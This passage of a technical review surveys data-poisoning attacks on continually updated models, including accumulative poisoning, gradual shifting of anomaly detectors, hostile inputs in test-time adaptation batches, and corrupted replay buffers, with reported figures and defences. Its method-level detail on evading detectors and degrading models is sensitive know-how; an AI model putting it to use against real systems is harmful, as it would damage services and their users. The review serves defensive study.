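A backdoor also stays hidden until something triggers it, but its trigger is an input to the trained model, so the attacker needs influence over both the training data and the model's later inputs. A trigger batch is training data that changes the model itself, so everyone who uses the model gets worse answers. A prepared model collapses only if the operator updates it again, while a backdoor works without further updates.

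### Altered gradients and altered images

The largest effects came in a simulation of federated learning. Pang and colleagues treated each example in a batch as a client and let the attacker alter the clients' gradients directly, while the server capped the length of the combined gradient at 10. Without preparation, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. After 1,000 preparatory steps, accuracy was still 82.09%, but one clean batch then lowered it to 27.66%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

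The attack needed fewer preparatory steps when the trigger batch was also poisoned. In a separate test, a clean trigger batch did no harm after 50 preparatory steps, with accuracy at 84.12%, but reduced accuracy to 41.71% after 500. A poisoned trigger batch reduced it to 68.68% after 50 steps and 15.59% after 500.

An attacker who could alter only images did far less damage. Pang and colleagues simulated this as online learning, with a limit on how much the attacker could change each colour value. These are the results for their loosest limit, a tenth of the full range:

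| Attack on images | Accuracy before last batch (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned batch, no preparation | 83.38 | 80.52 | 2.9 |
| Preparation, fixed poisoned trigger | 81.20 | 74.29 | 6.9 |
| Preparation, trigger improved at each step | 81.16 | 70.13 | 11.0 |
| The same, with higher momentum | 81.34 | 69.35 | 12.0 |

The 12-point drop in the last row is the largest in Pang and colleagues' main set of image experiments, but it depends on a change to the operator's training program that a supplier of images could not make. They raised the learner's momentum factor from 0.9 to 1.1 during the preparation. Momentum carries part of each past update into the next, and the higher factor made the influence of past updates grow instead of fade. The 11-point drop is a fairer estimate of what altered images alone achieved. Results were similar when they replaced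 the network's batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using statistics from each batch, with a method that does not use those statistics.

These figures also come from attacks that altered every image in each batch. When the attacker altered 10% instead of 100%, the drop fell from 12.03 points to 6.23 with an improving trigger, and from 6.67 to 2.15 with a fixed one. A fully poisoned batch could cause at least as large a drop as 2.15 points without preparation. Damage did not rise steadily with the share of images altered (altering 60% caused a drop of 12.40 points), so small differences between these results mean little.

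The gap between the two settings comes partly from how much the attacker can vary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a gradient for ResNet-18 has millions. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested how far images can make up the difference. At every training step, the attacker calculated a harmful gradient and then searched for images that would produce a similar one. The attacker knew the model's parameters but not the clean images in the batch.

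With ordinary gradient descent on a small image network, hostile images making up 1% of each batch caused training to diverge in three of four runs. These images had valid colour values but did not need to look like photographs, and the attack weakened when they had to stay close to real ones. Under Adam, a common update rule that rescales gradients, the attack did not ruin the model but did slow training. When 20% of the images were hostile, the model took 22 passes over the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 without an attack.

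Images alone can therefore ruin a neural network under some conditions. But this attack ran at every step and had no quiet phase, so it is weak evidence on whether images could cause a sudden collapse after a long period of normal accuracy. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing this, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a network on a simple rule with two inputs, then took one step on data that was 10% hostile, and accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. They acknowledge that such a task may be unusually easy to disrupt.

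### Gradient clipping and anomaly detectors

Gradient clipping caps the size of a gradient before the learner applies it. Pang and colleagues tested it in the federated simulation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the last update, for different caps on the length of the combined gradient:

| Last update | No cap | Cap of 10 | Cap of 1 | Cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned batch alone, scaled up 50 times | 10.18% | 72.07% | 83.14% | 83.66% |
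| Clean batch after preparation | 21.73% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |
| Clean batch after the strongest preparation | 11.17% | 21.17% | 61.87% | 76.55% |

Without a cap, preparation is unnecessary, because one sufficiently enlarged update reduces the model to guessing. A cap of 1 stops that attack almost completely. A prepared attack is harder to stop because it works with smaller gradients, though a cap of 0.1 prevented most of the damage at the moderate setting. This comparison gives only the accuracy after the trigger, so some of the loss at tighter caps may have happened during preparation, when an operator could have noticed it.

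The attack worked better against clipping on the MNIST digits. When each component of the gradient was capped at 0.1, a poisoned batch alone left accuracy at 98.28%, but 200 preparatory steps followed by a trigger batch reduced it to 51.28%.

Tight clipping also slowed the model's convergence on clean data, which matters most for a model that is still far from convergence. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) later tested a model that had already finished its burn-in. After 100 further clean batches, its accuracy was 86.2% with clipping and 84.4% without. They attribute the better result to slower training, which kept the clipped model closer to its starting accuracy of 86.3%.

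Pang and colleagues also scored the altered images with four anomaly detectors. One measured how densely stored clean examples surround an image in the network's internal representation. Another estimated the local dimension of the data from the image's distances to its nearest neighbours. The other two fitted bell-shaped distributions to clean examples and calculated how likely the image was under them. Images used to prepare the model scored as less abnormal on all four detectors than images from an ordinary poisoning attack with the same limit on changes.

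This comparison is limited because Pang and colleagues report scores but no detection rates or false alarms. The results show that accumulative poisoning is harder to detect than ordinary poisoning with these methods, but a detector with a well-chosen threshold might still catch many of the images.

### Repeating the attack

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack with altered images to test a method designed to detect it. They used the same network and burn-in length. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the preparation, then to 50.4% after the trigger batch. It also fell in two steps on SVHN, a collection of house numbers (94.6% to 85.4% to 70.4%), and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (59.0% to 42.9% to 32.6%).

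The collapse on CIFAR-10 was about twice as large as any that Pang and colleagues obtained with images, but the preparation was much easier to notice. The preparation lasted only one batch on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets before the training loss reached the threshold for releasing the trigger. A ten-point fall in accuracy would probably alert any operator who was watching it. In another CIFAR-10 test the preparation was better hidden, and accuracy was 81.4% before the trigger and 51.3% after it. Altered images may therefore be more dangerous than the original experiments suggested, although it is unclear why the two groups' results differ so much. Clipping reduced the final drop in the main CIFAR-10 test from 25.3 points to 4.6.

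Zhu and colleagues also ran the federated version for 500 preparatory steps. Without clipping, accuracy had already fallen to about 70% by step 100, although the attack is supposed to keep it near normal. With clipping, accuracy was 84% at step 100 and gradually fell to 79% by step 500. Clipping limited the harm in this test but also made the early preparation harder to notice.

Much of the later literature describes or cites the attack without testing it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls it significantly more destructive than traditional poisoning, a claim that fits the results for clipped gradients better than most of the image results. The 2026 stream experiments by Nwokoye and colleagues used flipped labels and random noise, so they do not test this attack either.

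### What the attacker needs

Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the model's full state at every step, including the random seeds in the federated case. Clients in federated learning receive the current model, so they could realistically know its parameters, but an ordinary customer of an online service could not. Zhu and colleagues tested an attacker who used older versions of the victim model, saved 10, 20 or 30 passes into training. The final drop was between 2.8 and 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 for an attacker with the current model. But their defence was active in all these tests, and an older copy of the victim model is still privileged information.

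In the federated simulation, a single client out of 100 could carry out the whole attack. That client calculates the combined gradient the attacker wants, subtracts the other 99 clients' gradients, and sends the difference. It must know what the others are about to send, which is far less plausible than knowing the model. This method also fails if the server clips each client's gradient before adding them up, because clipping caps how much one client can contribute. An attacker can then gain influence only by controlling more clients.

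A supplier of images has no such shortcut and must supply a large share of the stream. Altering every example in the 1,000 preparatory batches would mean altering 100,000 examples. Pang and colleagues put this at 4.76% of the data the model has received, because they count the 40 clean passes before the attack. This percentage understates the difficulty, since few services would take 1,000 consecutive batches from one contributor.

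The attacker must also know the trigger batch from the beginning, because every preparatory batch is calculated for it. This is easy if the attacker supplies the whole trigger batch, even a clean one, but much harder if the service mixes examples from many people, since the attacker would have to predict what the others will send. Clean batches arriving between the preparation and the trigger might also undo some of the preparation.

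Speed also limits the attacker. Pang and colleagues needed 2.47 seconds to prepare each batch, slightly longer than the 2.33 seconds for an ordinary poisoned batch. Zhu and colleagues, using a newer graphics card, measured normal training at about 0.02 seconds per batch. The attacker could therefore keep up with a service that updates every few seconds, but not with one that trains at full speed.

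The attack succeeds only if the collapsed model goes into use. An operator who tested every update before release would see the drop in accuracy and could keep the previous version, though that version would still be primed for the same trigger. Such tests are less reliable for some incremental learners. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* notes that a learner without access to data from earlier tasks can check its accuracy only on the current task. In its experiments, poisoned models kept a reasonable validation accuracy but did much worse on the full test data.

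## Misleading learners that update without labels

Some incremental learners update without labels. An anomaly detector may keep relearning what is normal from data it has just accepted as normal, and an image classifier may adjust to new conditions by training on its own predictions. In both cases, the current model determines what it learns next. An attacker therefore does not need to control any labels, and each mistake they cause can make the next one easier to cause.

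### Moving the centre of normal traffic

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed one of the simplest detectors of this kind. It represents each observation, such as a request to a web server, as a point x. It stores the centre c of the normal points and raises an alarm if a new point is more than a distance r from c. If the point is closer than that, the detector accepts it and updates the centre:

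c ← c + (x − c)/n

This is the running mean again, with a learning rate of 1/n. This time the attacker can't send a huge value, because the detector would reject it.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular exploit that lies outside the boundary. The best hostile point is on the line from the centre to the exploit, at distance r from the centre. The detector accepts this point, and the centre moves by r/n towards the exploit. The boundary moves with it, so the next hostile point can lie slightly further out. An attacker who supplies all the traffic shifts the centre by i/n radii with i points.

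If the detector averages every point it has ever accepted, i hostile points shift the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of points before the attack. Moving the centre by three radii then takes about 19n hostile points instead of 3n. But such a detector adapts poorly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried a fixed window that discards the stored point nearest to each new one, which should keep the stored points varied. The attack still progressed at a steady rate, and it was faster in data with more dimensions.

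Most attackers control only a share ν of the traffic. Suppose the centre has already moved by D radii. Each hostile point pulls it forward with a strength of 1, and each clean point pulls it back with an average strength of D. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii. The limit rises to 0.18 radii with 15% of the traffic and to a full radius with half. Sending hostile points for longer doesn't raise these limits.

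Kloft and Laskov compared the limit with 20 types of web exploit and 2,950 real requests. The exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. In a simulation of the exploit that required 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Sending that much traffic may be hard on a busy site but easy on a quiet one. A growing window adds little protection at these distances, because a shift of 0.18 radii takes 0.20n hostile points, compared with 0.18n for a fixed window.

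### A cap on false alarms

The limit ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector trains on every clean point. In practice, as the centre moves, some clean points fall outside the boundary on the far side. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the training data rises.

Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds the cap α, the system reloads a safe copy of the model and temporarily stops updating. The expected shift is then at most

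(ν/(1 − ν) + α) / (1 − α)

If the attacker controls 15% of the traffic and the cap is 0.5%, this is 0.182 radii, only slightly more than the 0.176 in the simpler case. The cap prevents rejected clean points from adding much to the shift, but it does not stop an attacker who already has enough traffic to hide an exploit.

The operator has to measure the false-alarm rate accurately, and Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data for a period such as 24 hours before training on them. In their own experiment, they estimated the rate from 500 clean requests. At a cap of 0.5%, the decision to stop updating would depend on two or three of those requests, so a working system would need a much larger sample and some assurance that it was clean.

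All these results concern missed attacks, and Kloft and Laskov classify the poisoning as an integrity attack. They mention that an attacker could instead send junk that triggers enough false alarms to make the operator turn off the detector, but they don't analyze this.

The same geometry gives a rough estimate of how much traffic an attacker would need to supply to cause denial of service by poisoning. If all clean points lie within one radius of the original centre, the detector rejects every one of them once its centre has shifted by more than two radii. Under the simpler formula, the attacker must supply more than two-thirds of the traffic to cause this shift, far more than is needed to hide an exploit. However, the detector would become unusable well before it rejected everything, and the formula ignores the clean points that drop out of training as the centre shifts.

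The cap also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the system from learning. Kloft and Laskov count the attack as a failure once the system stops updating, but this attacker has then succeeded. The detector still works with its old model, so the harm depends on how quickly normal traffic changes.

### The boiling frog attack

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that monitors traffic on many network links at once. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. Normal traffic lies mostly along these directions, so the detector raises an alarm when too much of a measurement falls outside them.

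The attacker prepares to flood a route by first adding irregular extra traffic to it. This increases the variation along that route, so at the next retraining one of the principal directions turns towards it. The later flood then looks like ordinary variation. In a boiling frog attack, the attacker starts with very little extra traffic and adds more each week. Each retrained model has already learned from the previous week's additions, so the next increase seems less unusual.

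In the group's early tests, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data and 24% after an attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. Increasing the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Using more principal components did not help.

The robust replacement chooses its directions using a measure of spread based on medians instead of variance. A few extreme values can dominate a variance but have little effect on a median. Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning distorted this version much less than the original. The attacks they studied are also integrity attacks, even though the flood that the detector misses may be a denial-of-service attack on the network.

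Detectors that combine models from many computers have a similar weakness. F-Secure's *poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes how one client can lower the alarm thresholds of a process-launch detector by reporting many rare but unrelated events.

### How a deployed model adapts

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model while it is in use. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog or snow, and the operator may have no labelled photographs of those conditions. The model therefore adapts to the unlabelled inputs that users send, usually one batch at a time.

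One common method changes the batch normalisation layers. For each internal feature z, such a layer calculates

z′ = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The mean μ and variance σ² normally come from the training data. During adaptation, the model recalculates them from the current batch, which corrects for an overall change such as darker images. The learned values γ and β rescale and shift the result, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

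This correction makes each user's answer depend on everyone else's input. Suppose nine legitimate inputs give a feature the whole-number values from −4 to 4. Their mean is 0, so normalisation leaves four negative values, four positive ones and a zero. If a hostile tenth input gives the value 100, the mean rises to 10 and all nine legitimate values become negative after normalisation. The standard deviation also rises, from about 2.6 to 30, so the normalised legitimate values are much closer together. Later layers receive much less information about how the legitimate inputs differ, even though the attacker hasn't altered those inputs.

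Recalculating the mean and variance has no lasting effect, because the next batch has its own. Many methods also change γ and β by gradient descent, and these changes carry over to later batches. Without labels, the learner needs some other loss, and a popular choice is the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. Entropy is low when the model is confident, so each update makes the predictions more confident, whether or not they are correct.

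### Hostile inputs in a shared batch

The first study of attacks on test-time adaptation was *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023). Its attacker knows the model and can read the other inputs in the batch. The attacker repeatedly adjusts a few images to raise the model's loss on everyone else's. The tests used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Each batch held 200 images. These are the error rates on the legitimate images when the model recalculated only its normalisation statistics:

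| Dataset | Hostile share of batch | Error, no attack | Error, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 10.73% | 28.02% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 34.52% | 58.41% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 47.79% | 79.03% |

Also updating γ and β made only a small difference. TENT, which minimises entropy, had an error of 75.01% on ImageNet-C under attack.

This is a degradation attack, but the damage from distorted statistics lasts only for the current batch, so the attacker has to keep sending hostile images. Wu and colleagues also tested an integrity attack, designed to make the model give a chosen wrong label to one legitimate image. On ImageNet-C, this attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials for all six adaptation methods when 5% of the images were hostile.

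As a defence, Wu and colleagues mixed the batch statistics with those from training and used only the training statistics in the last few layers. This reduced the success of the integrity attack on a standard ImageNet-C model by about 50% with little loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker could regain much of that success by sending a larger number of hostile images.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replaced the mean μ with the median. A single extreme value can move a mean by any amount, but hostile values can't move a median outside the range of the legitimate ones unless they make up at least half of the total. The results below are again for models that recalculate only the normalisation statistics, with batches of 200:

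| Dataset | Hostile share | No attack, mean | No attack, median | Attack, mean | Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 14.92% | 15.19% | 31.02% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 40.08% | 40.77% | 59.80% | 48.55% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 66.62% | 69.55% | 81.46% | 69.74% |

On ImageNet-C, the median removed nearly all the effect of the attack, but it added about three points of error when there was no attack. On the CIFAR datasets, it added under one point when there was no attack, but the attack still raised the error by seven or eight points.

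One reason for the remaining damage may be that the method still calculates the spread by averaging squared distances. In the ten-value example, the median stays close to 0, but the hostile value still inflates the spread to about 31 and squeezes the legitimate values together. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based spread, which defended well but lowered accuracy substantially.

They also attacked every batch in succession instead of a single batch after a clean history. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error under attack rose from 28.13% to 35.70% with the mean and from 20.30% to 25.84% with the median. The accumulation of hostile updates seems to explain only part of this increase, because the method that only recalculates statistics, and so carries nothing over from one batch to the next, also got worse (31.02% to 35.30% with the mean).

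### Attackers who cannot read other users' inputs

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger. An ordinary customer of a cloud service can't read other customers' images or the model's current parameters. Images designed for one batch may also spoil the predictions for that batch while having little effect on the updates that persist.

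The attacker knows the model's design and its original parameters, which are public for many popular models. The attacker sends batches among those of other users and trains a copy of the model to reproduce its answers. The attacker then uses the copy to design the next hostile batch, whose images must produce internal features similar to those of clean images. This similarity makes an update that harms the model on the hostile images more likely to harm it on clean ones too.

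Su and colleagues tested two kinds of hostile image. One makes the model uncertain among the wrong classes, which produces large updates. The other makes it confidently wrong, with the errors spread over all classes, and is meant to pass filters that remove uncertain inputs. The table gives error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C, at the highest level of corruption:

| Adaptation method | No attack | Uncertain images | Confidently wrong images |
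|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.54% | 18.12% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.00% | 19.06% |

Without adaptation, the model's error was 43.81%, lower than TENT's error under attack, so the operator would have done better to turn adaptation off. EATA filters out uncertain inputs, which helped against one attack but much less against the other. The attacks hardly changed the error of CoTTA and ROID. Both use a slowly moving average of past models, so a single hostile batch has little influence.

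Knowing the live parameters gave the attacker almost no advantage. With full access, the uncertain images raised TENT's error to 73.62%, about the same as with the copy. The attack by Wu and colleagues, adapted to these restrictions, raised the error only to 26.04%. The restrictions therefore greatly weaken some attacks, but they don't protect a simple learner from an attack designed to work within them.

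Su and colleagues added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. The first filter admitted only inputs on which the model was at least about 97% sure. It reduced the error under the uncertain images from 73.86% to 35.86%, but under the confidently wrong ones only from 54.07% to 46.24%. Also requiring consistent predictions for altered versions of each image reduced the errors to 20.05% and 24.01%. Adding a moving average of the model brought them to 19.76% and 20.22%, close to TENT's error without an attack. Randomly restoring some original parameters helped on its own but added nothing to this combination. The two attack objectives stayed the same throughout, so an attacker who designed one for the combined defences might do better.

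The filters gave mixed results. Park and colleagues found that hostile images often had low entropy, so removing uncertain inputs left many in place. Hostile images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. The attacker in that study could read the rest of the batch, which may explain why filtering looked even weaker than in the tests by Su and colleagues.

An attacker may not need any knowledge of the model. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attack that resubmits inputs the model has already misclassified. Since the model learns from its own predictions, repeating such an input can reinforce the mistake. Ordinary users could cause the same problem by accident, for example by sending a difficult photograph several times.

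Some recent work has moved away from general degradation. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning to federated systems in which each client adapts a model to its own unlabelled data. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an integrity attack meant to cause errors only on inputs that carry a trigger, because attacks that raise errors on all inputs or across a whole class are easier to notice.

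### Collapse without an attacker

A model that adapts for long enough can also fail on ordinary data. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains why. A model that gives every input the same label with complete confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so it satisfies the training objective perfectly but is useless. In the tests by Su and colleagues, TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C was 60.25% with no attack, compared with 46.23% for a model that did not adapt. An attacker may therefore only need to speed up a failure the learner is already prone to.

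It is also hard to tell when a collapse has begun. If most predictions fall into a few classes, the model may have collapsed, or users may be sending mostly inputs from those classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that resetting the model when its predictions became skewed improved long-term accuracy, even when some resets were false alarms.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (October 2026) reports that online adaptation can still collapse onto a few classes. Its method periodically classifies a bank of stored entries with the current model and resets the model if too large a share falls into any one class. Checking the bank should be less misleading than checking the incoming stream, because an attacker can directly change the stream's mix of classes.

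These resets are designed for accidental collapse, so their success there doesn't show how well they work against an attacker. An attacker who knows the rule could try to keep the predictions just below the threshold, or could trigger resets on purpose. Frequent resets would leave the service running but erase much of the model's adaptation. Similarly, repeatedly exceeding the false-alarm cap would stop a centroid detector from learning.

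## Corrupting stored examples and forcing the learner to forget

A neural network that trains on a new task can lose almost everything it learned before, because the updates change weights it also needs for earlier tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The two main protections are replaying stored examples and penalising changes to important weights, and an attacker can exploit either one.

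### Replay and weight penalties

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, measured forgetting in a detector that sorts network traffic into normal traffic and seven kinds of attack. They trained it on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled traffic, and introduced the eight classes in four stages of two. With no protection against forgetting, the detector's final accuracy across all eight classes was 0.52%. The two classes from the last stage make up the same share of the test data, so the detector apparently got those right and everything else wrong.

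Replay prevented almost all of this loss. Final accuracy was 0.9949 when the buffer held 1% of each class's training data and 0.9994 when it held 10%. A model trained on all the data at once reached 0.9997.

A weight penalty needs no stored data. After each task, the learner estimates how important each weight was, then trains on the next task with the loss

L_new(θ) + λ Σ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the previous task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind, did badly on the traffic data, with a final accuracy of 0.0324. Weight penalties generally do worse than replay when new classes keep appearing, and work better if the learner knows which task each input belongs to.

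### False labels in the replay buffer

A hostile example in the buffer can cause an update each time the learner replays it, rather than just once as in an ordinary stream. Suppose the attack on the running-mean learner is over and every new point is 0, but half the points it trains on come from a buffer in which one point in ten is a 10 and the rest are 0. The average training point is then 0.5, so w tends to 0.5 and stays near it while the buffer is unchanged. Without the buffer, w would soon return to 0.

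Many buffers do change. A common method, reservoir sampling, keeps a uniform random sample of everything received so far. If 10% of the first 1,000 points were hostile, their expected share of the buffer falls to 5% after 1,000 more points, all clean, and to 1% after 9,000 more. The poison fades, but far more slowly than in the learner without a buffer.

Ariffin and colleagues tested an attacker who can change the buffer but has no access to the model, for example after breaking into the buffer's storage or the labelling system that feeds it. At the end of each stage, the attacker gives every stored example a random wrong label, and the detector trains on these examples in all later stages. Final accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053 when the buffer held 1% of each class, and to 0.0052 when it held 5% or 10%. Accuracy on the classes from the first three stages fell from its peak by an average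 of more than 0.998.

The percentages describe the size of the buffer. The attacker always flipped 100% of the stored labels. In the last stage, even the smallest buffer supplied about 6,800 mislabelled training examples, compared with about 3,500 new examples.

The poisoned detector ends with almost the same accuracy as one with no replay at all. Both would be useless in practice, but their errors seem to differ. Ariffin and colleagues' figures suggest that the poisoned detector recognised the two newest classes well, although they conclude that it could not learn even these and gave almost everything a single label. Its macro-F1, which averages a score from 0 to 1 over the eight classes, was 0.2074, so the eight scores added up to about 1.66. Since it got almost nothing right in the older classes, nearly all of this must come from the two newest. The unprotected detector had a macro-F1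 of only 0.0014 because it also put the older traffic into the newest classes, whereas the poisoned detector probably learned the false labels and confused the older classes with one another.

A less thorough attack might do much less damage. If the attacker spreads the false labels evenly over the other classes, the correct label remains the most common until the attacker has flipped a large majority. With six classes in the buffer, as in the last stage, the attacker would have to flip five labels in six. Ariffin and colleagues did not test flipping less than 100% of the labels, and they used one dataset and one random seed.

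The class order also made forgetting unusually severe, because normal traffic appeared only in the first stage. When every stage included normal traffic, the unprotected detector finished with an accuracy of 0.77, though it still did badly on many attack classes. The researchers did not try the flipped labels in this setting, where new normal traffic would contradict some of them.

Any operator who checked accuracy would notice a collapse of this size, whereas a backdoor in the same buffer left overall accuracy above 0.97.

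### Other ways to corrupt replay

Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, studied how an attacker with much less information could target the stored examples of class-incremental learners, which add new classes over time. The attacker uses substitute models and data that do not overlap with the victim's training or test sets. It sees only the victim's predicted labels, without confidence scores, and cannot query the victim interactively. They tested several learning methods and substitute models and found significant vulnerabilities. Keeping the model and its training data secret may therefore not be enough to protect the stored examples.

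An insider who controls which stored examples the learner replays can do harm without altering any of them. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) found that skewing this choice lowered the final accuracy of plain replay on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 29.3%.

Some learners replay artificial examples from a generative model to avoid storing real ones, but the generator can learn the poison too. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a small checkerboard pattern to some images while the learner trained on the digits 0 and 1. The generator later produced images of the digits 2 and 3 with the same pattern, although the attacker had not touched those classes. Deleting the poisoned images would not have removed the pattern from the generator.

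### New data that erase an old task

An attacker who cannot reach the buffer may still be able to poison the data for a new task. To make the learner forget an old task, the attacker needs updates that raise the loss on that task, which requires the same opposed gradients as accumulative poisoning.

The simplest method is to insert examples of the old task with wrong labels, but an operator might notice old images in a new dataset. Li and Ditzler's *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022) instead alters images from the new task and keeps their correct labels. The attacker calculates the gradient that mislabelled old examples would produce, then adjusts the new images until their gradient points as nearly as possible in the same direction, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its full range. Training on the altered images then has an effect similar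 to training on mislabelled old ones.

The attacker knows the model's parameters and has data from both tasks, but does not know the importance values that the penalty uses. Li and Ditzler tested EWC, an online version of it, and a third weight penalty called synaptic intelligence. The learner trained first on handwritten digits, then on clothing images, and finally on another set of handwritten characters. These are the accuracies on the digits at the end:

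| Method | Clean data | 15% of new images altered | 10% mislabelled digits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 66.73% | 53.27% | 4.79% |
| Online EWC | 69.43% | 55.07% | 2.57% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 65.97% | 54.62% | 3.79% |

The altered images did far less damage than the mislabelled digits. They changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than two points, so EWC's average over all three tasks fell by under five points. An attack this selective is closer to an integrity attack than to denial of service. Li and Ditzler also altered 20% of the images, but they reported identical results for EWC and online EWC at that level, which suggests a copying error.

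In a second test, the five tasks were the same digits at different rotations. With 20% of the images altered, accuracy on the first task fell by about 14 points under synaptic intelligence and by about 6 under EWC.

In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) tried to make the learner forget all earlier tasks at once, which is closer to denial of service. Their attacker has the model's current parameters and the clean data for the next task, but has no data from earlier tasks and does not know which protection the learner uses.

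To replace the missing data, the attacker adjusts artificial images until the model assigns them to the old classes. Extra terms in the objective make the images smoother and match their internal statistics to those stored in the model's batch normalisation layers. The attacker then adds noise to the new task's images, choosing the noise so that a simulated training step on them raises the loss on the artificial images as much as possible. In a test with EWC, forgetting was about 28 points whether the attacker used these reconstructions or real data, compared with 5.2 without an attack.

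Abbasi and colleagues tested five weight-penalty methods on three image collections: CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, each divided into ten tasks, and tinyImageNet, divided into twenty. They poisoned the last task and compared the attack with random noise under the same limit, either 0.1 or 0.3 of the full pixel range. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by these numbers of percentage points from when the model first learned them:

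| Benchmark | No attack | Random noise, limit 0.1 | BrainWash, limit 0.1 | Random noise, limit 0.3 | BrainWash, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 24.7 |
| miniImageNet | 3.9 | 4.1 | 19.8 | 15.7 | 30.5 |
| tinyImageNet | 3.7 | 4.0 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 26.2 |

At the higher limit, random noise caused about half as much forgetting as the attack. The results at the lower limit are better evidence that the design of the noise matters, because random noise had almost no effect there.

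The figures in the table come from a "reckless" attacker, who ignores performance on the new task. A "cautious" attacker tries to preserve that performance in case the operator checks it, but with limited success. At the lower limit, the cautious attack reduced average accuracy on the new task from 69.6% to 59.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.1% to 40.6% on miniImageNet. The operator may still not notice the drop, since someone who has never trained on the task may not know what accuracy to expect.

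In all these tests, the attacker altered every image in the new task. An attacker could plausibly do this if one supplier provides the whole dataset, but it would be hard if many people contribute. When Abbasi and colleagues altered fewer images, the model forgot less, though they report that altering even a small share had some effect.

### Whether later clean training repairs the damage

Training on clean data repairs a model only if the new data contradict what the model learned from the attacker, as they do in the running mean. If an attack erases a task, the model may be unable to relearn it from the data for later tasks. Replay can supply the missing examples if the buffer is clean.

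The experiments on forced forgetting do not test recovery. Abbasi and colleagues measured accuracy immediately after the poisoned task, and Li and Ditzler poisoned every task after the first.

A weight penalty can slow recovery because it protects damaged weights along with useful ones. Suppose a weight should be 0, but an attack has moved it to 1. The next task is clean and has the loss ½θ², while the penalty is (k/2)(θ − 1)². Training then ends at

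θ = k / (1 + k)

With k = 4, this is 0.8. If the learner takes 0.8 as its new reference value, a second clean task reduces the weight to 0.64, and ten clean tasks reduce it to 0.11. Without the penalty, the first clean task would have removed the whole error.

Zhong and colleagues found something similar with backdoors. A backdoor introduced in the first of ten simple digit tasks still worked on all the later ones, but the effect was weaker on CIFAR images. They suspect that the CIFAR learners forgot the backdoor along with much of their legitimate knowledge.

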